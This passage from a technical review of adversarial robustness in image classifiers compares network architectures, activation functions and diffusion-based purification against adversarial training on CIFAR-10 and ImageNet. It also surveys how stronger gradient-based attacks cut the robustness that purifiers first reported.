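| Basic block: two 3×3 convolutions | 56.78 | |
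| Bottleneck: reduce the channels, convolve, expand them again | 57.49 | 0.71 |
| Split the convolution into parallel groups | 57.50 | 0.01 |
| Pass each group's result on to the next group | 59.48 | 1.98 |
| Rescale the channels, with a bypass | 60.48 | 1.00 |

The largest gain came from passing results between groups. This may be because it makes the network deeper with almost no extra overhead, which would fit the finding that deep, narrow networks do better.

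The last change uses squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that computes a weight for each channel and multiplies the channel by it. The standard version lowered robustness, perhaps because it suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. With an added connection that carries the original values around it, the module raised robustness instead.

The full designs, named RobustResNet, combine the new block with the new proportions. After the same training with TRADES, the smallest had 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 51.66% for WideResNet-28-10, which needs about the same computation and has nearly twice as many parameters. The largest had 56.29%, against 52.80% for WideResNet-70-16. Among designs found by automatic search, AdvRush had 52.90% in the same test, but RobNet had only 47.48%.

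### Smooth activation functions

An activation function transforms each value between layers. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU, which computes x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a similar shape, but its slope changes gradually. Adversarial training uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights, so this smoothness might make both steps work better.

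Earlier experiments supported this, but mostly with small networks and one set of training settings. Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each activation function. With 100 passes through the training data, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most cases. With 400 passes and weight averaging, SiLU did better. The benefit of smooth functions depends on the training method, and a comparison with a single setting can favour either ReLU or a smooth function.

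### A redesigned WideResNet-70-16

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for rules that would hold beyond CIFAR-10. They developed the rules on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, and kept its size near 26 million parameters. The table shows accuracy, in percent, as they added one change after another, under ten steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

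| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.59 | | |
| Deeper, narrower stages and a smaller last stage | 33.87 | 3.28 | The output changes less quickly with the input |
| Gentler shrinking of the image in the first layers, with more channels | 34.90 | 1.03 | Overlapping windows lose less detail |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43 | 1.53 | The network can adjust the weight of each channel |
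| SiLU instead of ReLU | 39.65 | 3.22 | Smoother gradients improve training |

Peng and colleagues found that the standard squeeze-and-excitation module improved robustness. They attribute their disagreement with Huang, Lu and colleagues to how much the module compresses its summary of the channels. In their tests on wide residual networks, robustness fell as compression increased.

They then applied the rules to CIFAR-10 networks. With 50 million generated images, the redesigned WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the standard version, a difference of 38 test images. When Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the standard network three times with a simpler method, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 points, so the 0.38-point gain is only weak evidence that the redesign helps at this scale.

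The gains were larger with less data, at 1.94 points without generated images and 1.31 points with one million. They also varied with the training method, so an architecture's advantage under one method is a poor guide to its advantage under another. For WideResNet-28-10, the redesign added 3.51 points with plain adversarial training, 0.31 with TRADES and 3.45 with one million generated images.

### Vision transformers on small images

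A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch draw on information from every other patch. A convolution combines only neighbouring values, which suits photographs, whereas a transformer has to learn from data which patches belong together and so usually needs more images. For years, wide residual networks led on CIFAR-10 while transformers led on the much larger ImageNet.

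Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, closed this gap with the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had used for WideResNet-70-16. They trained two sizes of transformer, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, which both split a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels.

Adding generated images to the training data, nine for every real one, raised a ViT-B/2's accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 56.85% to 73.77%.

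The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. ViT-B/2 reached 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for wide residual networks, and 94.35% with another optimiser, Lion. Lion barely helped WideResNet-28-10, raising its AutoAttack accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%, so Lion alone does not explain the transformers' lead.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
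|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.94 |

After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 is slightly more robust than either wide residual network and has a third of the parameters. It uses 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion for the standard WideResNet-70-16. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the team tuned β and the share of generated images for the transformers.

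Long training contributed more to the top score than the architecture did. Training ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its score by 2.77 points, while its lead over WideResNet-70-16 at 2,000 epochs was 1.48 points. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the 10,000-epoch run takes about 43 hours at the reported speed on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips, and the 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2 takes less than three hours.

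ViT-L/2 scored 74.94% in its team's own AutoAttack run, beating the 73.71% reached by the best wide residual network from Bartoldson and colleagues. That network trained for the same number of epochs on generated images that were more varied and slightly better. However, ViT-L/2 used roughly one and a half times as much computation, if a transformer's computation grows in proportion to its parameters. The result suggests that the scaling laws from Bartoldson and colleagues, which were fitted only to wide residual networks, may not set the limit for other architectures.

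Transformers still do badly without this much data. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 performed worse on CIFAR-10 under every adversarial training method in its comparison. It attributes this to too little data for training from scratch and to noisy gradients, which make the training attack inaccurate. The larger patches may also have contributed, since a CIFAR-10 image contains only four 16×16 patches unless it is enlarged first.

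### Design, size, data and computation

The results of Peng and colleagues and of Wu, Song and colleagues allow a rough comparison. All gains are in percentage points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Redesign WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 0.38 |
| Replace WideResNet-70-16 with ViT-B/2 | 0.62 |
| Redesign WideResNet-28-10, one million generated images | 3.45 |
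| Replace WideResNet-28-10 with WideResNet-70-16, one million generated images | 3.36 |
| Train ViT-L/2 five times longer | 2.77 |
| Use 50 million generated images instead of one million, and train longer | 5.67 |

With one million generated images, the redesigned WideResNet-28-10 scored 65.11%, about the same as the 65.02% of the standard WideResNet-70-16, which is seven times larger. More data and longer training improved robustness far more than any architectural change in these studies. The standard WideResNet-70-16 rose about 20 points, from 50.19% with plain adversarial training to 70.69% with the full recipe.

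The effect of architecture is also hard to separate from that of size. Networks with the same number of parameters can differ twofold in computation, as with WRN-34-R, and the RobustResNets show that networks matched on computation can differ twofold in parameters. Matching computation is probably more useful, since it largely determines how long adversarial training takes.

Identical training settings do not guarantee a fair comparison of architectures, because the best β depends on the width and the best weight decay depends on the activation function. A fair comparison would tune each architecture separately with the same total computation, but few researchers have the computing resources to do this.

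Add-on modules also make it hard to isolate the effect of architecture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) inserts a module into ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 and keeps the optimiser, the attack and the number of epochs fixed. But the module adds its own loss terms, so any gain reflects a change in training as well as in architecture.

### Image-level Wasserstein attacks

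There is almost no comparable evidence on architecture for image-level Wasserstein attacks. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 tests of these attacks use one small network, ResNet-18. Hu and colleagues found that increasing capacity did not close the robustness gap that remained after their training, but this one result is not enough to separate the effect of size from that of design.

The findings for L-infinity attacks need not apply. For a small L-infinity budget, the possible rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the absolute gradient entries. For a small Wasserstein budget δ, it is

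δ · max (gⱼ − gᵢ) / Cᵢⱼ, over all pairs of pixels i and j in the same colour channel

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the pixels. This ignores the limits on pixel values. The result depends on the sharpest contrast in the gradient between nearby pixels, not on the gradient's total size. An architecture whose gradients vary smoothly across the image might therefore resist Wasserstein attacks better, even if it did no better against L-infinity attacks.

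The NAS-Bench-201 networks would suit a test of whether architecture also affects robustness to Wasserstein attacks, since trained copies already exist. The test would run the exact-projection attack from Wu, Wang and Yu on a few hundred of them, at budgets well below 0.001.

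## Input preprocessing compared with adversarial training

A preprocessing defence can be added to an existing classifier without retraining it, and need not be designed for a particular attack. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training has kept far more of its reported L-infinity robustness under stronger tests. Most preprocessing defences lost much or all of theirs once the attacker accounted for the preprocessing.

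### Fixed transformations

The earliest preprocessing defences used standard image operations. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana et al., 2017) tested five of them on ImageNet.

| Transformation | What it does | How it should stop an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Enlarges 30 random crops of the image and averages the predictions | Moves and stretches the perturbation |
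| Reduced bit depth | Rounds each colour value to one of eight levels | Rounds small changes away |
| JPEG compression | Compresses the image at quality 75 out of 100 | Discards small changes |
| Total-variation smoothing | Drops half of the pixel values at random and builds a smooth image that fits the rest | Removes fine speckle |
| Quilting | Rebuilds the image from 5×5 patches of clean photographs | Replaces every altered pixel |

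Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a flat grey area and rises if an attacker makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. The smoothing step computes an image with low total variation that stays close to the pixel values the step kept.

Xu and colleagues had proposed reducing the bit depth earlier in 2017, as part of a method called feature squeezing. Reducing the bit depth removes some of an attacker's changes but enlarges others. Eight levels are about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises a value from 112 to 120, both round to 109 and the change disappears. But 122 rounds to 109 and 130 rounds to 146, so a change of 8 becomes one of about 36. If pixel values are spread evenly, 22% of changes of 8 cross a rounding boundary and the rest disappear, so the average change is still 8.

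Guo and colleagues mainly assumed what they call a gray-box attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and weights but does not know about the transformation. The attacker alters an image to fool the undefended classifier, and the defence then transforms the altered image before it is classified. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The classifier labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly with cropping, and it labelled 30–40% correctly with smoothing or quilting. Its accuracy on clean images was 76%. The best defence, which also trained the classifier on transformed images, stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks.

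Random resizing, from Xie and colleagues (2018), works in a similar way. It enlarges a 299×299 image by a random amount and places it at a random position on a black 331×331 background, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. In their test, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the images correctly against an attacker who had prepared for a small number of these combinations. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible.

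Some transformations have drawbacks even without an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that smoothing slows classification because it solves an optimisation problem for every image, and that quilting lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Attacking through a transformation

Guo and colleagues thought smoothing and quilting would be hard to circumvent because they are random and have no usable gradient, but Athalye and colleagues found ways around both the randomness and the lack of a usable gradient.

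For a transformation g without a usable gradient, they use an approximation. The attack runs the real transformation to find out what the classifier sees, but computes the gradient as if the transformation did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This works because g(x) usually looks much like x, so a change that raises the loss at g(x) tends to raise it at x too. In the rounding example, the true gradient at 122 is zero. If the approximate gradient is positive, PGD raises the value in steps of 2. The rounded value stays at 109 through 124 and 126, then jumps to 146 at 128. Each step is less accurate than with a true gradient, so the attack may need more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it there as well, the attack became much weaker or failed.

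For a random transformation t, the attack maximises the average loss over many random draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ℓ(f(t(x)), y)] = E[ ∇ℓ(f(t(x)), y) ]

At each step, the attack draws several versions of t, computes the gradient through each one and uses the mean gradient to update the image. The attacker does not need to know which version the defence will use, and does not need to try all 12,528 combinations if most share the same weaknesses.

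The table compares the reported accuracies, in percent, with those under these attacks. The budget is 0.031 in L-infinity distance, except in the first row, where Guo and colleagues used a Euclidean budget.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
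| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 47 |

On ImageNet, the attacker also had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The attack on random resizing counted as successful only if it worked all ten times.

Two preprocessing defences have been tested on CIFAR-10 in combination with adversarial training. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating network to replace the input with a more probable image nearby, did not make an adversarially trained network more robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

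Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, but could not lower the reported accuracy of adversarial training.

Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, replaces the input with the nearest image that a generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images among the generator's outputs that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, so mapping inputs to realistic images does not guarantee correct labels.

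### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models, the image generators that also supply extra training images for adversarial training, revived interest in preprocessing. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image in two stages. It first adds random noise:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The constant t* sets the amount of noise on a scale from 0 to 1, and α falls as t* rises. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1, which gives an α of about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. On the 0–255 pixel scale, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 41, while the attacker's change shrinks from 8 to 7.6.

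Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the object in the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images, but the two may still be far apart. Suppose we add up all 3,072 pixel values, after flipping the sign of each value the attacker decreased. The attack shifts this sum by about 7.6 × 3,072, or 23,000, while the noise typically shifts it by only 41 × √3,072, or 2,300, because random changes mostly cancel out. The perturbation is hard to see in the noisy image but still clearly present, so the defence depends on the denoiser removing it along with the noise.

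In the first test, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. The attack averaged gradients over 20 random draws, and the test used only 512 images because of the computation required.

When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic in the same paper, robust accuracy dropped by 31 points to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. The higher robust accuracy should be read with caution, because the randomness either gave real protection or just made the attack fail.

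### Getting the gradient right

An attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through the classifier and the whole denoising process, which runs a large network about 100 times per image. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images by solving a second equation backwards. In theory this gives the right gradient, but small errors in the solver make the reconstructed images drift away from the real ones.

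Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened denoising process instead of using the adjoint method. The shortened process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the gradient computation fits in memory. The attack uses it only to choose changes to the image, which are then tested against the full defence. With 200 rounds of PGD and 20 random draws per round, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

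The choice of attack also made a large difference. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack's standard version for deterministic networks. The approximation from Athalye and colleagues was weaker still, leaving accuracy at 81.45%. It treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged, which is a poor approximation because the purifier adds a lot of noise and redraws the image.

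Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy. GDMP, which steers the denoised image back towards the input to preserve its content, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Without steering, its robust accuracy was 38.44%. With a steering rule based on structural similarity, its clean accuracy rose to 93.75% but its robust accuracy fell to 6.88%. Steering towards the input probably preserves the attacker's changes along with the image's content. DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero.

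Later tests with exact gradients support the lower figure for DiffPure. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 45.83% accuracy with 200 rounds and 20 draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports 42.75% for a purifier with the same kind of diffusion model. An earlier attack, from *DiffAttack* (2023), had left it at 61.57%. The 2026 paper also retested an older purifier based on an energy model (a network that scores how realistic an image is), and the purifier's accuracy dropped from 54.90% to 6.08%.

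Exact gradients are easy to compute incorrectly. The usual technique saves the intermediate images and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several errors in existing implementations. In some, rounding caused the backward pass to run the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. Others did not reuse the same random noise. For purifiers such as GDMP, the software also ignored the path by which the original image influences the steering.

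With these errors corrected, an attack of only ten rounds lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% with one purification per image, compared with 62.11% in earlier work by Liu and colleagues. *TARO* (2026) describes a related problem with purifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Their cleaning steps already contain gradients, so the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default.

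### Random draws and repeated attempts

Averaging gradients over random draws works well if most draws share a weakness. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that with diffusion purifiers they often don't. For example, brightening part of an image might fool the classifier after half of the purifications, and darkening it might do so after the other half. The two gradients then cancel out and the attack makes no progress.

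DiffHammer looks for the largest group of purification draws that one perturbation could fool. In each round, it estimates how likely each draw is to belong to this group, gives the likelier draws more weight and updates the perturbation. It saves time by combining the gradients at the purified images and passing the result back through only one purification. DiffPure's average accuracy on a WideResNet-70-16 was 42.54% under DiffHammer, compared with 52.73% under ordinary PGD. DiffHammer usually came close to its best result within 10 to 30 rounds.

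Wang, Fu and colleagues also changed what counts as a successful attack. DiffPure is random, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs it to fail only once. If DiffPure labels an image correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it does so in ten independent attempts is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). DiffPure's accuracy was 22.66% when an image had to be labelled correctly after each of ten purifications.

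Part of this drop is unrelated to the attack. Even on clean images, DiffPure got all ten purifications right only 76.56% of the time, compared with 90.98% for a single purification. Requiring all ten to be correct makes sense for a login system that allows several tries, but less sense for measuring how often an attack works on the first attempt. The result is also not comparable with the accuracy of a deterministic network.

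With corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 17.19% in the ten-purification test. They then suggested purifying each image several times and taking the most common label. Voting over ten purifications raised robust accuracy to 39.45%, with 91.02% accuracy on clean images. That robust accuracy is close to the average for a single purification, so voting recovers most of the accuracy lost to repeated attempts without making the classifier much harder to fool. Lee and Kim had also found that combining many purifications improved clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

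The table collects the L-infinity results for DiffPure at 8/255, in percent.

| Test | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD through a shortened denoising process | 46.84 |
| Li and colleagues | Exact gradients | 45.83 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | More weight on draws with a shared weakness | 42.54 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, majority of ten purifications | 39.45 |
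| Wang, Fu and colleagues | All ten purifications must be right | 22.66 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, all ten must be right | 17.19 |

The classifiers and test images differ between rows, and samples of 256 or 512 images give a margin of error of several percentage points. The differences among the results between 39% and 47% therefore mean little, but the drop from 70.64% is far too large to be chance.

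Kassis and colleagues disagree with Wang, Fu and colleagues that special attacks are necessary, arguing that an ordinary attack with correct gradients can already steer the denoiser towards images of the wrong class. Their proof describes this as changing the denoiser's weights, although the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The experimental results are mixed. With the same corrected gradients, DiffHammer did better than the ordinary attack when DiffPure had to get all ten purifications right, leaving 10.16% of images correctly classified instead of 17.19%. The difference is 18 images out of 256, which is probably more than chance. Under majority voting, the two attacks were almost equal on DiffPure, and the ordinary attack was clearly stronger on GDMP.

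### Purification and adversarial training under the same attacks

Lee and Kim tested purifiers and adversarially trained networks with both PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255. The table includes their own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, with more noise in the later rounds, and combines ten such runs. The adversarially trained networks come from Gowal and colleagues (2021) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), who used extra images. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column is an estimate from the published settings, assuming one denoising step per step of added noise.

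| Classifier | Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Denoiser runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training (Gowal) | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 | 0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.60 | about 100 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 | 4,700 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial training (Rebuffi) | 92.22 | 69.97 | 66.56 | 0 |
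| WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 90.43 | 51.13 | 66.06 | about 100 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.53 | 56.88 | 70.31 | 4,700 |

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so the lower of each defence's two figures is the better estimate. By that measure, adversarial training leads Lee and Kim's purifier by about 8 and 10 points on the two classifiers, and DiffPure by 15 to 17. With AutoAttack alone, Lee and Kim's purifier would rank first for both classifiers.

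The tests were not perfectly matched, because PGD ran for 200 iterations against the purifiers but only 20 against the adversarially trained networks. This probably matters little, since the figures for the trained networks come from AutoAttack. The later attacks on DiffPure would widen the gap between the two defences. Adversarial training has also improved, to about 74% robust accuracy.

DiffPure has also lost its advantage in clean accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 labels about 95% of clean images correctly, and DiffPure lowers that by about five points. In 2021, adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy by more than this, but the best adversarially trained networks now reach 94% to 96%.

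The two defences also differ in when they need computation. Adversarial training adds computation only during training. A purifier usually works with an existing classifier and diffusion model, but it runs the denoiser for every image. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that the computation needed for purification rises in proportion to the number of denoising steps, and presents a method intended to reduce that number.

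Slow purification also makes robustness tests slow. An attack with 200 rounds and 20 draws per round on a 100-step purifier runs 400,000 denoising steps per image, and must also compute gradients back through them. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a purifier with only nine denoising steps took two days on two A100 graphics processors. A first attempt to attack a stronger version had done no better than random noise. Athalye and colleagues argue that the extra computation should not count as robustness, because lengthening an attack does not make the classifier harder to fool.

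Recent tests still differ in strength. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients, 200 rounds of PGD and 20 draws, in line with the advice from Lee and Kim and from Li and colleagues. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.23% across three distances, but its main comparison uses approximate gradients. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 81.45% under an approximate-gradient attack to 46.84% under a stronger one, so the PurSAMERE figure provides little evidence of how input preprocessing compares with adversarial training.

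### Combining the two defences

A defender can purify an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues found that this improved robust accuracy, but they used AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Lee and Kim used PGD with better gradients and found that it reduced robust accuracy. For a network from Gowal and colleagues, robust accuracy was 69.03% without purification, 58.24% with it, and 52.97% with twice as many steps of added noise. For a network trained with TRADES, the figures were 55.32%, 54.02% and 51.52%.

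Wang, Fu and colleagues also found that purification usually weakened adversarially trained networks. DiffPure lowered one network's average accuracy from 60.0% to 51.75% under the strongest attack they tried. A few combinations with another purifier seemed to help under some attacks, but other attacks on the same combinations removed most or all of the gain.

A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained network learned from images with small, deliberate changes, not from images redrawn by a diffusion model. Purification adds its own errors and may remove details the network relies on. Training a classifier on attacked and purified images together might avoid this, but each training step would have to run the denoiser many times.

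### Attacks that the defender did not expect

Supporters of purification can reasonably answer the L-infinity results by pointing out that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, whereas a purifier is trained without attacks and so is not tied to one distance measure. Nie and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 and three attacks: an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, a Euclidean attack with a budget of 1, and StAdv, which bends the image slightly by shifting its pixels.

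| Defence | Clean | L-infinity | Euclidean | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on L-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Training on Euclidean attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Training on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure has the highest accuracy in every column, but its figures come from attacks that used adjoint gradients. Attacks with better gradients cut its L-infinity accuracy on other classifiers by more than 20 points, so its figures for the other two attacks may also be too high. They would still have to fall a long way to reach the L-infinity network's 4.8% accuracy under StAdv.

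The best evidence for the defenders' reply comes from tests at a smaller Euclidean budget, 0.5. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 kept 79.45% accuracy, slightly more than the 78.80% of the best network of that size trained specifically against Euclidean attacks. Under DiffHammer, DiffPure with a larger classifier averaged 74.49%. Its accuracy at this budget has therefore held up fairly well under stronger testing.

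The amount of noise may explain the difference in results between the two distances. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 can change an image by up to 1.74 in Euclidean distance, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. In the calculation above, the L-infinity attack shifted the weighted sum by about ten times as much as the noise did. A Euclidean change of 0.5 shifts the corresponding sum by only about three times as much as the noise does, so the noise hides more of it.

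Purification also relies on some assumptions about the attack. Nie and colleagues found that the best amount of noise depended on the type of attack, with t* between 0.075 and 0.15, so a defender who does not know which type to expect has to choose a compromise.

Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that adding more random draws did little to counter. It passes the image through a series of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and adjusts the filters separately at every pixel to fool the classifier. This changes the image's shading smoothly instead of adding speckle. A denoiser removes speckle because photographs rarely contain it, but smooth shading looks like part of the picture. Under this attack, DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 kept only 3.13% accuracy, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and GDMP kept 0.39%.

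This attack is limited by a score from a network that estimates how different two images look to people, not by an L-infinity budget, so the 3.13% can't be compared directly with the L-infinity figures. The result also doesn't show that adversarially trained networks would do better, but it does rule out the broad claim that purification protects against any change too small to notice. Purification doesn't require choosing a distance measure in advance, but it still protects against some kinds of change much better than others.

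### Preprocessing and Wasserstein attacks

There is very little evidence on preprocessing as a defence against image-level Wasserstein attacks. The clearest result is from MNIST, where Wong and colleagues found that binarisation, which turns every pixel black or white before classification, barely helped against their attack.

Binarisation works well against L-infinity attacks on handwritten digits because most pixels start close to 0 or 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and rounding restores it to 0. A Wasserstein budget doesn't limit the change to any single pixel. If a white pixel is next to a black one, the attacker can move slightly more than half a unit of brightness from the white pixel to the black one, and rounding then swaps their colours. Without binarisation, the attacker would have to move a whole unit to get the same image, so binarisation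 can roughly halve the amount of brightness the attacker has to move.

For diffusion purifiers, the closest result to a Wasserstein test may be DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly, because such shifts also tend to produce small Wasserstein distances. But StAdv has a different budget and can use only smooth distortions, and the figure was measured with the weaker type of gradient.

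The noise calculation suggests that added noise would hide a Wasserstein attack with a budget of 0.005 less well than an L-infinity attack at 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image of average brightness, the Wasserstein attacker can empty about 15 pixel values into their neighbours, which changes the image by about 2.6 in Euclidean distance, compared with at most 1.74 for the L-infinity attack. However, the Wasserstein change consists of a few isolated specks, which a denoiser might recognise and remove more easily than a faint pattern across the whole image. The calculation doesn't show which effect is larger.

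A useful experiment would run the exact-projection attack from Wu, Wang and Yu against an ordinary ResNet-18 with DiffPure in front of it, using exact gradients and at least 20 random draws per step. A budget of 0.005 would allow a comparison with their adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 56.8% accuracy under this attack at that budget. Majority voting would keep chance failures from dominating the result.

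## Whether protection against one distance carries over to another

The most direct evidence comes from a small residual network that Wong and colleagues took from earlier work on provable defences. This network was trained to be provably robust to L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. It classified 66% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 61% under the original Wasserstein attack at a radius of 0.1. An undefended ResNet-18 classified 3% correctly under the same attack. On MNIST, a network with a similar guarantee also withstood much larger Wasserstein radii than an undefended one, though its accuracy eventually fell to zero.

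The certified network's 61% needs retesting, because the original attack misses most of the harmful changes within its budget. Wong and colleagues' Wasserstein-trained network also lost only about five points at this radius, but it later collapsed under Hu and colleagues' stronger attack, and the certified network might do the same. Hu and colleagues did not retest the certified network, and Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results cover only undefended and Wasserstein-trained networks.

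The L-infinity guarantee does not help here, because on an average image it covers every Wasserstein change only up to a radius of about 0.000005. The two networks also differ in architecture, so an undefended copy of the small network would be a better baseline than the ResNet-18.

### Wasserstein training and everyday changes

Hu and colleagues tested the opposite direction by applying fixed shifts, rotations and blurs to test images and comparing an undefended network with the one they had trained on Wasserstein attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent and the average Wasserstein distance of each change on their scale.

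| Change | Undefended | Wasserstein-trained | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 94.5 | 84.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 93.6 | 81.7 | 3.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 91.6 | 82.8 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 64.1 | 70.6 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 35.1 | 69.5 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 15.4 | 24.7 | 2.2 |

Wasserstein training nearly doubled accuracy under the mildest blur. It also raised accuracy after a 20° rotation by 6.5 points, although Hu and colleagues call blur on CIFAR-10 the only case in which the training helped. Under shifts, the trained network was less accurate than the undefended one by about the same margin as on clean images.

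The gain under blur may come from how the training images were generated. The entropy term in projected Sinkhorn spreads each pixel's brightness over its neighbours, as blurring does, so the network may have trained on slightly blurred images. The gain did not extend to MNIST, where accuracy under the mildest blur fell from 98.6% to 88.0%.

These results weaken the claim that the Wasserstein distance captures natural changes. It tracks the size of a shift better than the Euclidean distance does. When the shift grows fourfold, the Wasserstein distance grows 3.7-fold and the Euclidean distance only doubles. But it is a poor predictor of how much a change reduces accuracy. A 5° rotation and a 3-pixel blur are equally far from the original in Wasserstein distance, yet the undefended network keeps 91.6% accuracy under the rotation and 35.1% under the blur.

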